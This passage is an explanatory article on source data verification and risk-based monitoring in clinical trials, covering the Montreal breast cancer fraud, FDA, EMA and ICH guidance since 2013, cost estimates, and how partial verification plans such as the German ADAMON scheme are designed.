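# Risk-based monitoring and partial source data verification in clinical trials

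## What is source data verification, and why did trials check everything?

A clinical trial tests a treatment by giving it to some volunteers and something else to others, then comparing their outcomes. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, rarely treats participants itself. Hospitals and clinics, called sites, enrol and treat them and report the data to the sponsor. The sponsor therefore has to decide how far to trust a large database about participants it has never met, filled in mostly by other organisations' staff.

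Source data verification (SDV) means comparing the values a trial site reported with the source data, the first record of each fact, which is usually in the patient's medical record. A monitor, who checks the site for the sponsor, makes the comparison. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, date the earliest reported use of SDV to 1746. In its fullest form, 100% SDV, the monitor checks every reported value for every participant. Since 2013, US and European regulators have encouraged sponsors to verify only part of the data and to focus on data where errors are most likely and would do the most harm. This approach is called risk-based monitoring.

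### One date of death

When a patient dies in a cancer trial that measures survival, the date of death is probably the most important value that patient contributes. The date passes through four places before it reaches the published result, and an error can enter at any of them.

A patient's death is first recorded in the hospital notes by a doctor or clerk, who may record it wrongly. If the patient died at home or in another town, the trial site may hear of it weeks later or never. Sometimes trial data have no separate source record. GAO's *NIH Extramural Clinical Research* (1996), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes an eye trial in which staff entered test results straight onto the study's data sheets and not into the patients' medical records, so monitors had nothing independent to compare them with.

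Next, someone at the site finds the date in the notes and copies it onto the case report form (CRF), the paper or electronic form the site uses to report to the sponsor. According to Hamidi and colleagues, this copying from medical records has the highest error rate of any step in data processing. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) gives examples of errors from a British trial of 533 patients with advanced cancer. Late in the trial, monitors went back to the hospital notes, and the researchers compared the results with the original database. The date of death differed for 13 patients. Two dates were off by exactly a year (7 September 2003 in one set, 7 September 2004 in the other), one by exactly a month, and several by a day or two.

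In a trial that runs on paper, as this one did, someone then types the form into the database and may introduce more errors. With an electronic form, filling in the form and entering the data are one step. The British database had drop-down lists and automatic date checks to limit errors. Such checks can reject a date of death that falls before the start of treatment, but they are little help when someone enters 2003 instead of 2004 and both years are plausible.

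Finally, the statistician uses the date to calculate the time from randomisation (when chance assigned the patient to a treatment) to death. If the database has no date of death, the analysis counts the patient as alive up to the last recorded contact and ignores anything after it. In the British trial, the monitors found 29 deaths that were missing from the original database. All 29 patients died after their last recorded follow-up, most of them towards the end of the trial, so the omissions need not have been copying errors.

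SDV covers only the middle of this path. It can show that the form or the database differs from the notes, but not that the notes are right, and it does not detect mistakes in the analysis. Hamidi and colleagues therefore distinguish discrepancies from errors, terms that are often used loosely. A discrepancy is a difference between two records, either or both of which may be wrong, while an error is a difference from the truth. When monitors find a discrepancy, they raise a query, a formal request for the site to explain or correct the value, but the answer may not establish what really happened. Many studies of SDV count discrepancies rather than errors because nobody established the true value.

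Monitors can also make errors. In the British trial, they recorded one patient as "still alive" but also gave a date of death, 1 April 2005.

### Other ways of checking

Comparing values cannot reveal an event that the site never reported, because the form has no value to compare. Finding such an event requires source data review (SDR), which means reading the records to judge whether the site conducted the trial properly. SDR can also find problems with consent. GAO noted that only about 71% of participants in one breast cancer trial had given written consent before their surgery. Every consent date on the forms could have matched the hospital's copy despite this failure. Monitors often read the whole record while verifying values, so studies may credit SDV with findings that came from SDR.

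On-site monitoring covers everything the sponsor's staff do when they visit a trial site. SDV is one of the most common tasks, but monitors also account for the drug supply, review consent forms and the logs of patients screened, and talk to site staff about recruitment. Central monitoring happens away from the site. Tudur Smith and colleagues include in it checks for consistency over time, statistical searches for odd patterns within and between sites, and comparison with outside sources such as death registries. Some of these checks are very simple. For example, a rule that no living patient may have a date of death would have caught the entry for 1 April 2005.

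An audit is an independent examination of a site, separate from its monitoring. An official review by a regulator is usually called an inspection.

### The Montreal fraud

Histories of trial monitoring usually emphasize a scandal in the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a network of more than 450 American and Canadian hospitals. The University of Pittsburgh coordinated the network, and the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) funded it. One of its trials, B-06, was among the first to show that, for many women, removing only the tumour and then giving radiation works as well as removing the breast.

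Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St Luc Hospital in Montreal, enrolled 1,511 patients in 22 of the network's studies between 1977 and early 1991. Federal investigators found that he had submitted falsified data on 99 of these patients, and that 14 of the studies contained fraudulent data. Most of the falsifications made ineligible patients look eligible, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Sues Canadian Hospital for $500,000 for Breast Cancer Research Fraud* (1995).

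The story reached the public in March 1994, and Congress held a hearing the next month. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Apologizes For Mismanagement Of NSABP, Says Fisher Resisted Criticism* (1994) reports an NCI official's account that NSABP's auditors had photocopied records, taken them back to Pittsburgh, and looked at a small, fixed number of charts from each hospital, however many patients it had enrolled. If 99 charts in 1,511 are false, a random sample of ten will include none of them about half the time. Even when the sample does include a false chart, the auditor may not recognize it as false.

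Stricter auditing followed. NSABP was to send people to the hospitals to look at the primary data, such as the x-ray itself. A new Clinical Trials Monitoring Branch at NCI took charge of quality assurance. The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Require Prompt Publication Of Data Affected By Falsification* (1994) describes new grant terms that NCI was considering, which would require networks to report any irregularity at once, tell NCI whenever an audit took place, and meet deadlines for reanalysing tainted data. NSABP's new head proposed that patients sign a form confirming the dates that made them eligible.

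The details of this case don't fit well with the idea that it taught everyone to check everything. The network's own data centre first noticed the suspect data, which was closer to central monitoring than to a monitor comparing charts at a bedside. The network was then slow to report problems at two hospitals, and more SDV would not have shortened either delay. The head of the network took about three months to establish that fraud had occurred at the first hospital, by GAO's account, and another five to tell NCI. A record flagging an irregularity at a second Montreal hospital sat in the Pittsburgh office from September 1993 until visiting NCI staff found it the following March.

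The US government did not go on to demand full checking either. A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent agency, recommended regular on-site monitoring of all clinical centres as a minimum. NIH declined to adopt this across the agency, arguing that trials differ too much to monitor in one way. Its institutes mostly reserved monitors for their larger and more complex trials, because monitoring required money and time. The official responsible for one Alzheimer's trial at 35 sites estimated that using monitors had delayed data entry by six months, but thought monitoring was worth the delay.

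NCI's auditors checked data on 1,554 of the 1,809 B-06 patients enrolled outside St Luc and concluded that the data were adequate, as Christian and colleagues report in *The National Cancer Institute audit of the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project* (1995). Reanalysis without Poisson's falsified data confirmed the trial's main finding.

### What companies thought regulators wanted

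The scandal explains why publicly funded cancer trials got stricter audits, but not why drug companies verified every value. The companies more likely did so because they believed regulators expected it.

In 1996 regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a common guideline for Good Clinical Practice through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). *International Conference on Harmonisation; Good Clinical Practice* (1997), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) printing of the text, gives the aim as a single standard that would let each region accept the others' data. A company hoping to sell a drug in all three regions had reason to read the guideline cautiously.

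The guideline describes a general "need for on-site monitoring, before, during and after the trial", and reserves reliance on central methods for exceptional circumstances. Tudur Smith and colleagues say that people frequently misinterpreted this, and made site visits routine where they were inefficient or unnecessary. FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) takes a similar view, saying that the guideline advised sponsors to fit their monitoring to the trial's objective, design, complexity, size and endpoints, and even allowed for no visits. The misreading is understandable, because the text does treat visits as normal, but the industry itself decided to verify every value during those visits.

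US regulations were even vaguer. They require sponsors to monitor their trials but do not specify how. FDA issued no specific guidance on monitoring between 1988 and a draft in 2011, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Draft Guidance* (2011). FDA said that companies running major trials typically visited each site every four to eight weeks, at least partly because they thought the agency preferred frequent visits with 100% verification.

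Checking everything was mainly a practice of commercial trials. Some government agencies and cancer research networks visited sites only once every two or three years. Regulators had also relied on large heart attack trials that had no regular on-site monitoring.

Trials also kept checking everything for commercial reasons. Participants at a 2019 workshop pointed out that sponsors and the contractors who run trials for them used SDV to measure work, evaluate sites and price bids (Duke-Margolis, *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations*, 2019). The percentage of values verified is easy to write into a contract, and sponsors can cite it to reassure an inspector. Hamidi and colleagues object to people concluding that the data were correct because someone had compared them all with the source.

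### What it cost

People often say that SDV takes 25 to 40% of the cost of a trial and 46% of on-site monitoring time. Hamidi and colleagues repeat both figures, but their sources are old and rather thin. The 46% comes from a 2006 article in the periodical *Monitor*. The cost range comes from the same article, a 1999 workshop report, a survey of Swedish drug companies and a 2016 literature review.

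The estimates also measure different things. The 2005 Swedish survey put SDV at half the cost of activities related to Good Clinical Practice, which are only part of a trial's cost. A study of cardiovascular trials, which Tudur Smith and colleagues cite, put all on-site monitoring at 25 to 30% of costs. FDA's figure of up to a third, which ECA Academy's *Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* quotes, also covers site visits and full SDV together. Duke-Margolis puts SDV alone at about 25% of the budget of phase 3 (large, late-stage) trials.

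If on-site monitoring is 25 to 30% of the cost of a trial, and SDV is 46% of on-site monitoring, then SDV is roughly 12 to 14% of the total, about half the low end of the usual range. This estimate is not very reliable either, because it combines figures from different trials and assumes that cost is proportional to time. We can safely conclude that SDV was a large expense, but nobody has a good recent measurement of how large. The Swedish survey estimated the cost at 90 million US dollars for one company's phase 3 programme. In the British cancer trial, verifying only the survival outcome would have cost about £21,400, assuming two hours per patient.

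### Early doubts

Some people in the field had been uneasy about this for years. The 1999 workshop report suggested deciding in advance how much error a trial could tolerate. Its closing chapter, the National Academies' *Final Comments*, gives as examples 1 to 5 errors per 1,000 values for a trial's primary endpoints (the outcomes that decide its main result), but 2 or even 5 per 100 for secondary ones. Setting different limits means accepting that some values deserve more attention than others. The report also advised designing trials so that fewer errors occur.

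In 2008 James Doroshow of NCI, which had tightened its audits after Montreal, told another meeting that he had data suggesting that reviewing 10% of patient cases was enough for an on-site audit. He said that reviewing more did not improve the information, according to the National Academies' *Data Collection Standards and Monitoring*. The same year a group of trial statisticians drew attention to a European stroke trial in which one site had fabricated data on 438 patients. Central checks found the fabrication first, after on-site monitoring had missed it.

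The most influential critique came from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that FDA, universities, companies and patient representatives formed in 2008. It surveyed how organisations monitored their trials. At least 80% of companies and their contractors used on-site monitoring, compared with less than a third of academic and government groups. A third or fewer used central data to guide, target or replace visits. The choice of method varied with the type of organisation and did not appear to be based on evidence.

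CTTI's *Effective and Efficient Monitoring as a Component of Quality Assurance* then proposed a different definition of quality as "the absence of errors that matter", meaning errors that meaningfully affect patients' safety or the interpretation of the results. CTTI called single-minded checking of every data point "misguided". Sponsors and regulators should agree before a trial starts which data are critical and need verification, and sponsors should then measure the error rates in those data during the trial.

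The definition is good, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Poisson's falsifications arguably did not matter to the interpretation of B-06, because its main result held without his data. But they plainly mattered to the women who testified in Congress, one of whom had chosen her own operation based on that trial. A sponsor listing critical data has to decide beforehand whether to include eligibility dates like the ones he altered.

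## What have regulators asked for since 2013, and what did sponsors do?

In August 2013, FDA finalised the monitoring guidance it had released in draft two years before. It advised sponsors to identify their critical data and processes before a trial starts. These should ordinarily include the eligibility criteria that exclude people the treatment might harm and limit the trial to the people it is meant to study. Most of Poisson's falsifications would probably have fallen into this category. FDA also listed informed consent, the handling of the trial drug, the endpoints, deaths, withdrawals, and serious adverse events (SAEs), which are harmful events, such as hospital admissions, that sites must report quickly.

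FDA's examples of data that might not be critical are body temperature, body weight and the other medicines a participant takes. A protocol may require sites to record all of these, but a small error rate in them would not change the trial's outcome.

### What FDA recommended in 2013

FDA thought that in some trials there may be "minimal benefit" in comparing every value for every participant at every visit. It wrote that it may be enough to compare the most critical values for a sample of participants and visits, and to treat the result as an indicator of how accurate the data are. A sponsor can therefore skip checking the less important kinds of data and check the important kinds in only some of the participants.

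The reasoning is statistical. If a few sites record the wrong age for a few participants at random, the comparison between treatments hardly changes. A handful of errors in the endpoint can change it a great deal, and so can a failure to report a rare but dangerous side effect. The argument depends on the errors being random, because even uncommon errors can bias a result if they lean one way in one treatment group.

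The guidance is FDA's advice on how to meet the vague US rules on monitoring, and it is not legally binding. FDA explains that "should" means recommended, not required, and that sponsors may use another approach if it satisfies the law. Sponsors could therefore keep verifying every value after 2013 without breaking any rule. FDA lists 100% data verification as one possible extent of monitoring, alongside targeted or random review. It expected companies to keep making some site visits for the foreseeable future, but fewer than before.

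FDA described a growing consensus that attention to the most critical data protects participants and quality better than routine visits and full verification do. But it acknowledged that there were few empirical data to show that any method of monitoring, including on-site visits, worked better than another. Two studies comparing methods were still running (a later section covers their results), and FDA relied partly on its own experience of reviewing protocols and inspecting trials. It was therefore encouraging companies to move to an approach that was cheaper and easier to defend in theory, although neither the new approach nor the old one had much evidence behind it.

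### Europe's tolerance limits

Three months later, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, published its *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (2013). It too had begun as a draft in 2011. A reflection paper carries even less force than FDA guidance, and EMA said this one was meant to open up discussion. It still had some weight because the working group that adopted it consisted of the inspectors who check trials for compliance, whom sponsors were trying to satisfy by verifying everything.

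The inspectors wrote that current practice was expensive and that too many trials still had quality problems that sponsors could have avoided. In their view, perfection in every aspect of a trial is rarely achievable or would take far more resources than it is worth.

Regulators' main proposal was the quality tolerance limit, a range of acceptable variation that the sponsor sets in advance for each measurement and procedure it considers most important. The sponsor does not act on variation within the range. If something falls outside it, the sponsor looks for the cause and may increase monitoring. At the end of the trial, the sponsor reports how well the trial stayed within its limits.

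EMA's example is a measurement due one hour after a dose. If the trial is tracking how quickly the drug enters and leaves the blood, a sample taken a few minutes late may be useless, so the limit might be one to three minutes either way. If staff are only checking blood pressure for safety, a reading within 15 minutes of the due time may be just as good. Without such limits, a monitor might query a blood pressure reading taken at 68 minutes, and the site would have to respond.

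Limits can apply to SDV too. EMA suggested that sponsors consider how accurately sites copy their data when deciding how much to verify. It gave an example of a monitoring plan with more central monitoring and auditing, SDV targeted at the variables that matter for the trial's objectives, and "no or reduced SDV on others". A monitor would then visit a site if there were warning signs, such as long delays in entering data or reporting SAEs, or blood pressure readings that keep ending in the same digit.

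A sensible limit is hard to set. Suppose a sponsor tolerates errors in 1% of values and investigates any site where a check of 200 values finds five or more errors. If errors occur independently, about one in twenty sites with a true error rate of 1% will be investigated by chance, and more than a quarter of sites with a 3% rate will pass. Checking more values improves both figures but adds to the cost the sponsor was trying to reduce.

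Statisticians raised this sort of problem almost at once, at an EMA and CTTI meeting in December 2013. EMA's *Workshop on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (2014) summarises the talks. Marc Buyse, whose company CluePoints works on statistical monitoring, pointed out that it is difficult to choose thresholds in advance and to allow for chance in sites' numbers. Dirk Hasenclever of the University of Leipzig thought sponsors should set tolerance limits only where they could justify them on substantive grounds. He also warned that blindly following checklists and guidelines is a major risk in risk analysis.

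### Into Good Clinical Practice

Until 2016 the international guideline kept its 1990s wording, which treated site visits as normal and reliance on central methods as exceptional. On 9 November that year the regulators in ICH (by then renamed the International Council for Harmonisation) adopted a revision, E6(R2). They kept the old text and added passages on quality management and monitoring. Sponsors could now choose on-site monitoring, a combination of on-site and central monitoring, or central monitoring alone where they could justify it, and were supposed to write down the reasons for their choice.

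This mattered more than further advice from a single agency because E6 applies across regions, though its legal force differs between them. FDA issues E6 as guidance, with its usual disclaimer. In the EU, the Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 requires sponsors to take "appropriate account" of the ICH guidelines. It also requires them to monitor their trials adequately, but leaves them to determine the extent and nature of the monitoring from an assessment of the trial. Neither the guidance nor the regulation requires anyone to verify a particular share of the data.

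FDA's *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (2023) came ten years after the agency's original guidance. It consists of eight questions and answers and is also non-binding. FDA was slightly firmer on SDV than in 2013, writing that SDV "may be a part" of a risk-based approach and that the sponsor's risk assessment should guide how much of it to do. FDA also wrote that sponsors who concentrate on the most critical data and processes should be able to run a good trial without necessarily visiting every site frequently or doing extensive SDV.

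FDA also said that, besides the risks they predicted at the start, sponsors should watch for problems that nobody anticipated and for unlikely ones that would do serious damage. When sponsors find an important problem at one site, they should have a way to work out whether other sites have it too. This is sensible, but it limits how far a sponsor can cut monitoring, because a plan that checks only a short list of critical values will not easily find a problem that nobody anticipated.

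A monitoring plan should now describe how the sponsor will sample records and explain why the sample is representative. If the sponsor uses a risk-based approach, FDA may also ask during an inspection to see the original risk assessment and any updates.

### The current guideline, E6(R3)

ICH then rewrote the guideline from scratch. The third revision, E6(R3), consists of principles, Annex 1 on applying them to trials generally, and Annex 2 on less conventional designs. ICH's regulators endorsed the principles and Annex 1 on 6 January 2025, and these came into effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. FDA published its version on 9 September 2025. Its Federal Register notice (2025) lists no separate effective date and restates that the guideline binds neither FDA nor the public. FDA classed the guideline as a deregulatory action.

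According to EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), monitors should check the accuracy, completeness and consistency of the reported data against the source records. They can do this "on the basis of using samples", with help from data analysis where appropriate. Sponsors may need to change the sample's size or the kinds of data in it if earlier monitoring or other signs suggest the data are poor.

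The same passage tells monitors to verify that data "of higher criticality" agree with the source. This could mean that they must check every critical value for every participant and may sample only the rest, or that they may sample the critical data too, as FDA had suggested in 2013. The second reading seems more natural, since the sentence about samples comes first and covers all the reported data, but a cautious compliance department would probably choose the first.

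Regulators' position on central monitoring has clearly changed since the 1990s. Central monitoring can now complement site visits, reduce their number or extent, or "be used on its own". Sponsors can use it to choose which sites to visit and to look for problems at one site or across many, including data that may be unreliable. Monitors can also do site monitoring without travelling, by reading source records through a secure remote connection.

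E6(R3) uses tolerance limits more narrowly than EMA's 2013 paper, which applied the term to almost anything a sponsor might measure, from the timing of a blood sample to the delivery of monitoring reports. Under E6(R3), sponsors should set acceptable ranges "where relevant", such as quality tolerance limits for the trial as a whole. If the trial goes outside a range, the sponsor should check for a systematic problem and describe important cases in the trial's final report.

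Neither E6(R3) nor any of the earlier documents bans 100% SDV or sets a minimum or maximum percentage to check. A sponsor with a small first trial of a risky drug could verify everything and still follow the guidance. FDA advises that such a trial may need more intensive monitoring. Regulators do, however, object to using full verification by default in every trial.

### Annex 2 and data from ordinary care

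ICH adopted Annex 2 later, on 3 June 2026, and EMA's committee for human medicines followed on 25 June, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. It takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. Canada has applied it since 4 November 2026. FDA and the British regulator had announced no dates by early December, as Dawn Wydner, a compliance consultant, reports in Clinical Leader's *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data*.

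This annex covers trials that take place partly in participants' homes, trials built into routine treatment, and trials that use "real-world data", such as hospital records or insurance claims collected for another purpose. SDV is harder with such data. In a conventional trial, the sponsor can send a monitor to read participants' notes, but when an endpoint comes from a registry or an insurer, the original records belong to an organisation that may not know about the trial.

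EMA publishes the annex together with the rest of E6(R3). Under the annex, how much access sponsors need to source records depends on the importance of the endpoint. For minor, exploratory endpoints, sponsors may be able to rely on an assessment of the systems and processes that produced the data, without looking at individual records. For the main endpoints, they may also need to confirm that an event such as a heart attack happened, and should arrange access to the source records for that purpose. If the owner of the data refuses, the sponsor should consult the regulators.

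The newest part of the guideline partly returns to checking data against source records. It allows most of these data to go unchecked against individual records, but it does not allow a sponsor to skip checking the main endpoint just because someone else owns the evidence.

### What sponsors did

Sponsors moved slowly. At the December 2013 workshop, Thorsten Vetter of EMA reported that only a few companies had asked the agency for advice on reduced monitoring. Their requests concerned large late-stage trials in heart and metabolic disease. Such trials seem a natural place to start because they can have many participants and fairly objective endpoints, so full on-site monitoring is expensive and a single wrong value does little harm.

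Some organisations had begun experimenting. Cancer Research UK, a charity that sponsors early trials of cancer drugs, had been visiting its sites every three to four weeks and verifying all the data. It started a pilot in which staff scored each site as low, medium or high risk, and used the score to decide how often to visit and what percentage of the data to verify. The pilot aimed to cut visits by 20%, and an interim review found that it had done so and that the data were ready for use significantly faster. The summary gives no figures on errors, so it does not show whether data quality suffered.

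Target Health, an American company, went further in a urology trial that began in August 2012. It first discussed the plan with FDA and the Canadian regulator. The 18 sites screened 656 people and treated 180, and staff typed results directly into the electronic form during the visit. This removed the step of copying from the notes, so there was much less for SDV to check. Monitors visited each site after its first two or three participants, then reviewed incoming data daily from the office. The company reported close to 100% compliance with the protocol. But there was no comparison group, the sites had unusually intensive training, and the company was describing its own trial.

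The larger drug companies worked through TransCelerate, an industry consortium, which presented a shared method and a case study of a large trial at the same workshop. But in an industry survey just before the pandemic, the use of reduced SDV was still only about 20%, more than six years after FDA and EMA had both said in writing that sponsors did not need to verify everything.

In 2020, Covid-19 closed many hospitals to visiting monitors. Sponsors had to postpone visits, read records remotely, or rely more on the data they already had. FDA had noted in 2013 that privacy, security and technical problems might keep sponsors out of hospitals' electronic systems. It had suggested workarounds for some documents, such as having sites send in the signed pages of consent forms or upload them to a secure website. The pandemic gave sponsors and hospitals a strong reason to solve the problems with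 remote access.

Figures for the use of "remote" or "risk-based" monitoring tend to overstate how many trials have reduced SDV, unless the survey included a separate question about SDV. A monitor who compares every value with the source over a remote connection is still doing 100% SDV, and a company can add central statistical checks and still verify everything at the site.

Sponsors still seem to find proportionality difficult. In a December 2026 article in Clinical Leader, a trade publication, Wydner writes that "proportionate" is the word organisations struggle most to put into practice. Her firm advises companies on compliance, so she has some interest in the problem being hard, but EMA's inspectors made a very similar complaint in 2013.

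### Why sponsors hesitated

Regulators had told sponsors that they could check less data and that doing so would save money, but sponsors were still reluctant.

Fear of inspections is probably the biggest reason sponsors kept verifying everything, and it was not irrational. Full verification spares a sponsor from explaining which data it left out. If it verifies only a sample, it has to document how it assessed the risks, why it chose those data and that sample, and what it did when the results looked bad, and an inspector can disagree with any of this. If the inspector loses confidence in the data, the sponsor may have trouble getting its drug approved, and for a promising drug that could cost far more than paying monitors to check everything.

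FDA's instructions to its inspectors did not help much at first. In 2013, FDA pointed out that its manual for inspecting sponsors was compatible with risk-based monitoring, but the manual referred to site visits and did not discuss central monitoring. It directed inspectors to check whether sponsors had followed their own procedures. That was reasonable, but a complex plan with thresholds and triggers is easier to depart from than a plan to check everything.

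Regulators also sent mixed signals about cost. EMA gave the high cost of oversight as one reason to change it. Yet at the workshop the following month, Gabriele Schwarz, who led Germany's clinical trial inspectors, warned companies against using the new approach to cut quality control without improving how they planned their trials. She said saving money was no excuse for less oversight. Both positions make sense, but a manager who had to propose a 50% cut in SDV might reasonably have expected inspectors to be suspicious.

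According to Vetter's talk, EMA wanted companies that asked for advice to set out the advantages and disadvantages of their plan in a balanced way, explain why it would give data good enough for approving a drug, specify what would trigger extra monitoring at a site, and say how they would report success or failure. EMA did not ask for a trial proving that reduced monitoring was non-inferior to full monitoring, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Nobody could have supplied that proof in 2013, but without it, it was hard for a company to be sure that its justification would be good enough.

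Some obstacles came from within the industry. EMA blamed deadlines and pressure from investors, a general aversion to risk, misunderstanding of the rules, and the division of trials among many specialised firms, each with its own priorities. It thought these habits were very difficult to change. Contractors whose monitoring fees depended on the amount of SDV had little reason to recommend less of it.

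Site visits also do useful things besides SDV. As FDA noted, monitors have historically trained site staff and given them feedback, and a visit gives a sense of how carefully a site works. Sponsors who make fewer visits need other ways to do these things, such as online training or regular calls. Otherwise, part of the money they save comes from no longer doing this work.

Sponsors should have less reason to fear inspections now than in 2013, because the international guideline includes sampling and central monitoring, and inspectors work from the same text. Sponsors still have to explain their choices. Wydner expects inspectors in 2027 to look for a visible link between the risks a sponsor identified and the oversight it chose, and for a record of who decided what when a warning sign appeared. Under EMA's text of E6(R3), regulators should not routinely ask for a sponsor's audit reports,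 so that auditors can write frankly. A sponsor's risk assessment has no such protection from FDA, which may ask to see it.

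## How is a partial verification plan designed?

A sponsor that verifies only part of its data describes its approach in a monitoring plan, which monitors follow at the sites and inspectors may later read. The sponsor has to identify the critical data, rate the trial's risk, decide how much of each kind of data to check at each site, tell monitors how to choose the participants whose data they will check, and specify in advance what will trigger more checking.

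The main published example is a German scheme from 2009, which both EMA and FDA cited in their 2013 documents. The scheme, usually called ADAMON after the project that tested it, was written for trials that universities and hospitals run without a commercial sponsor. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked at sites in 11 trials.

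### Naming the critical data

In the German scheme, each trial has its own list of critical data, which the researchers call key data. Auditors later checked the sites for serious faults in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, endpoint assessment, and SAE reporting. These areas overlap heavily with FDA's list. A sponsor could start from them and identify which values on its own CRF belong to each.

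EMA suggested using failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering in which a team rates each thing that might go wrong by how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how easily someone would notice it. The last rating matters because SDV is more useful for errors that automatic checks are likely to miss, such as a date of death that is wrong by exactly a year.

Some sponsors seem to start from a template instead. Two recent protocols, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain* and *Implant-free loop tenodesis compared to arthroscopic anchor tenodesis*, cover a psychosomatic and a surgical treatment, yet both require 100% SDV of consent, eligibility, randomisation, the primary endpoint and adverse events (only those of special interest in the surgical trial), and 20% SDV of everything else. The wording is nearly identical, and both trials use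 the same monitoring contractor.

The list is sensible, since these data matter in almost any trial, but a template won't include anything specific to one trial. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* (Tudur Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2014), which describes the methods of a trials unit in Liverpool, gives the example of trials in which a blood test guides the dose. In those trials, the sponsor should also watch for missing or invalid blood samples.

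### Rating the trial's risk

The German scheme has three classes: K1 (high risk), K2 (intermediate) and K3 (low). The team first assesses how much risk the treatment adds to ordinary medical care. It then looks for other risk indicators concerning the participants or the reliability of the results. It also asks whether the trial is robust, meaning that its procedures are simple and its primary endpoint is reliable and easy to assess.

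A trial is K3 only if it is robust, its treatment is about as risky as ordinary care, and there are no other risk indicators. It is K1 if the treatment is markedly riskier than ordinary care, or if the treatment is somewhat riskier and the trial has other risk indicators. All other trials are K2. Participants in a K3 trial can still be seriously ill. Of the three K3 trials in the test, one treated early-stage Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, and another compared stitches with staples in bowel surgery.

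Under the scheme, monitors do almost as much in K1 trials as they would under extensive monitoring, so the researchers left these trials out of the test. The evidence for the scheme therefore doesn't cover the riskiest trials.

Ratings of this kind probably capture the severity of errors better than their likelihood. The clinical trial unit at Basel's university hospital has used an adapted version of the scheme since 2012. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017) examined 43 studies there and found that those rated high risk tended to produce fewer monitoring findings. So did sites with experienced staff and studies with an electronic database. In Basel's version, staff experience and the use of an electronic database could change the length of monitoring visits but not their frequency.

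This evidence is weak because only nine of the studies had a high rating, the researchers judged the patterns by eye from graphs, larger studies had more findings anyway, and monitors often didn't record problems they fixed on the spot. But hospitals may well put their most careful people on their riskiest trials. If so, a low rating could mean fewer visits to the sites that make more mistakes.

There are many other scales. The *Risk Based Monitoring Toolbox* (2015), a collection of methods from the European research network ECRIN, includes a French scale with four levels and a Nordic one that rates probability and severity separately. Researchers tested whether different people gave the same trial the same rating, using 53 protocols for the German scale and 200 for the French one. Such agreement is good, but it doesn't show that the ratings predict errors.

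Basel's definitions of its risk categories overlap, so a trial with a higher treatment risk and one participant-related risk indicator fits both "intermediate" and "high". The Liverpool unit scores each hazard and calculates a total for the trial, but Tudur Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can be subjective. They advise looking closely at the individual scores as well, presumably because a trial can have a low average score despite one severe hazard.

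### Setting the level of checking

In a K2 trial, a monitor visits each site soon after it has recruited one or two participants and judges whether it has "noticeable problems". The monitor considers how well staff follow the protocol and Good Clinical Practice, and whether the site has the resources to run the trial. The project manager confirms the judgement, and the monitor reviews it every year.

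At all K2 sites, monitors confirm that every participant exists and gave consent. If a site has no noticeable problems, they visit at least once a year and verify the key data for at least 20% of its participants. If it has problems, they generally visit at least three times a year and verify the key data for at least 50%. At both kinds of site, they also check every value for one participant in the sample. This is meant to catch systematic errors, which a site repeats for the same reason.

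K3 sites get a single visit. The monitor confirms that everyone recruited so far exists and has consented, and verifies key data for at least 20% of them, but doesn't check anyone's record in full.

Consent verification stays at 100% in every class, which seems right. A sample can show that about 95% of participants signed the correct form, but it doesn't help the other 5%, who may have joined a trial without properly agreeing to it.

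For example, a K2 site might have 30 participants and 1,000 values for each, 100 of which are key. Existence and consent together count as one extra check per participant. If the site has no noticeable problems, the monitor makes those 30 checks and samples six participants, checking all 1,000 values for one and only the 100 key values for each of the other five. The total is 1,530 checks. If the site has problems, the sample grows to 15 participants, still with one full check, and the total rises to 2,430.

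The table compares these figures with other plans for the same site. The K3 figure assumes all 30 participants have joined by the visit.

| Plan | What the monitor checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full verification | All values for all 30 participants | 30,000 |
| 100% of critical data, 20% of the rest | Consent and key values for all 30, and a fifth of the other 27,000 values | 8,430 |
| K2, noticeable problems | Consent for 30, all values for 1, key values for 14 more | 2,430 |
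| K2, no noticeable problems | Consent for 30, all values for 1, key values for 5 more | 1,530 |
| K3 | Consent for 30, key values for 6 | 630 |

The psychosomatic and surgical protocols use the plan in the second row. Both describe their trials as low-risk, yet this plan needs more than 13 times as many checks as the German scheme's low-risk plan, even though either could be described as "20% SDV". The number of checks also rises quickly if the list of critical data grows. Another 100 key values per participant would add 2,400 checks to this plan, but only 500 to the 20% version of K2.

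Counting checks exaggerates how much time partial verification saves. Full verification involves 12 to 20 times as many checks as the K2 plans, but in the trial that tested the scheme, monitors spent only 2.7 times as long on site under extensive monitoring. Monitors have to talk to staff and find the right records however few values they compare, and once they have a page of notes open, checking a few more values takes little time.

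ECRIN describes four other strategies, all from a 2010 article:

- Monitors check 20% at the screening and baseline visits (the ones before treatment starts). They stay at 20% if the quality is good and go up to 100% if it is poor.
- Monitors check 100% at those early visits, then drop to 20% if the quality is good.
- The sponsor sorts forms into three tiers, and monitors check 100%, 20% or none of them.
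- Monitors check all forms at the early visits, then all of the critical forms and none of the others.

In a simulation using 30 finished trials, the last of these found the largest number of critical errors for the money. That result is reasonable, but the simulation could include only errors that somebody had already found. So many plans use 20% that the figure looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation.

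### Picking the participants

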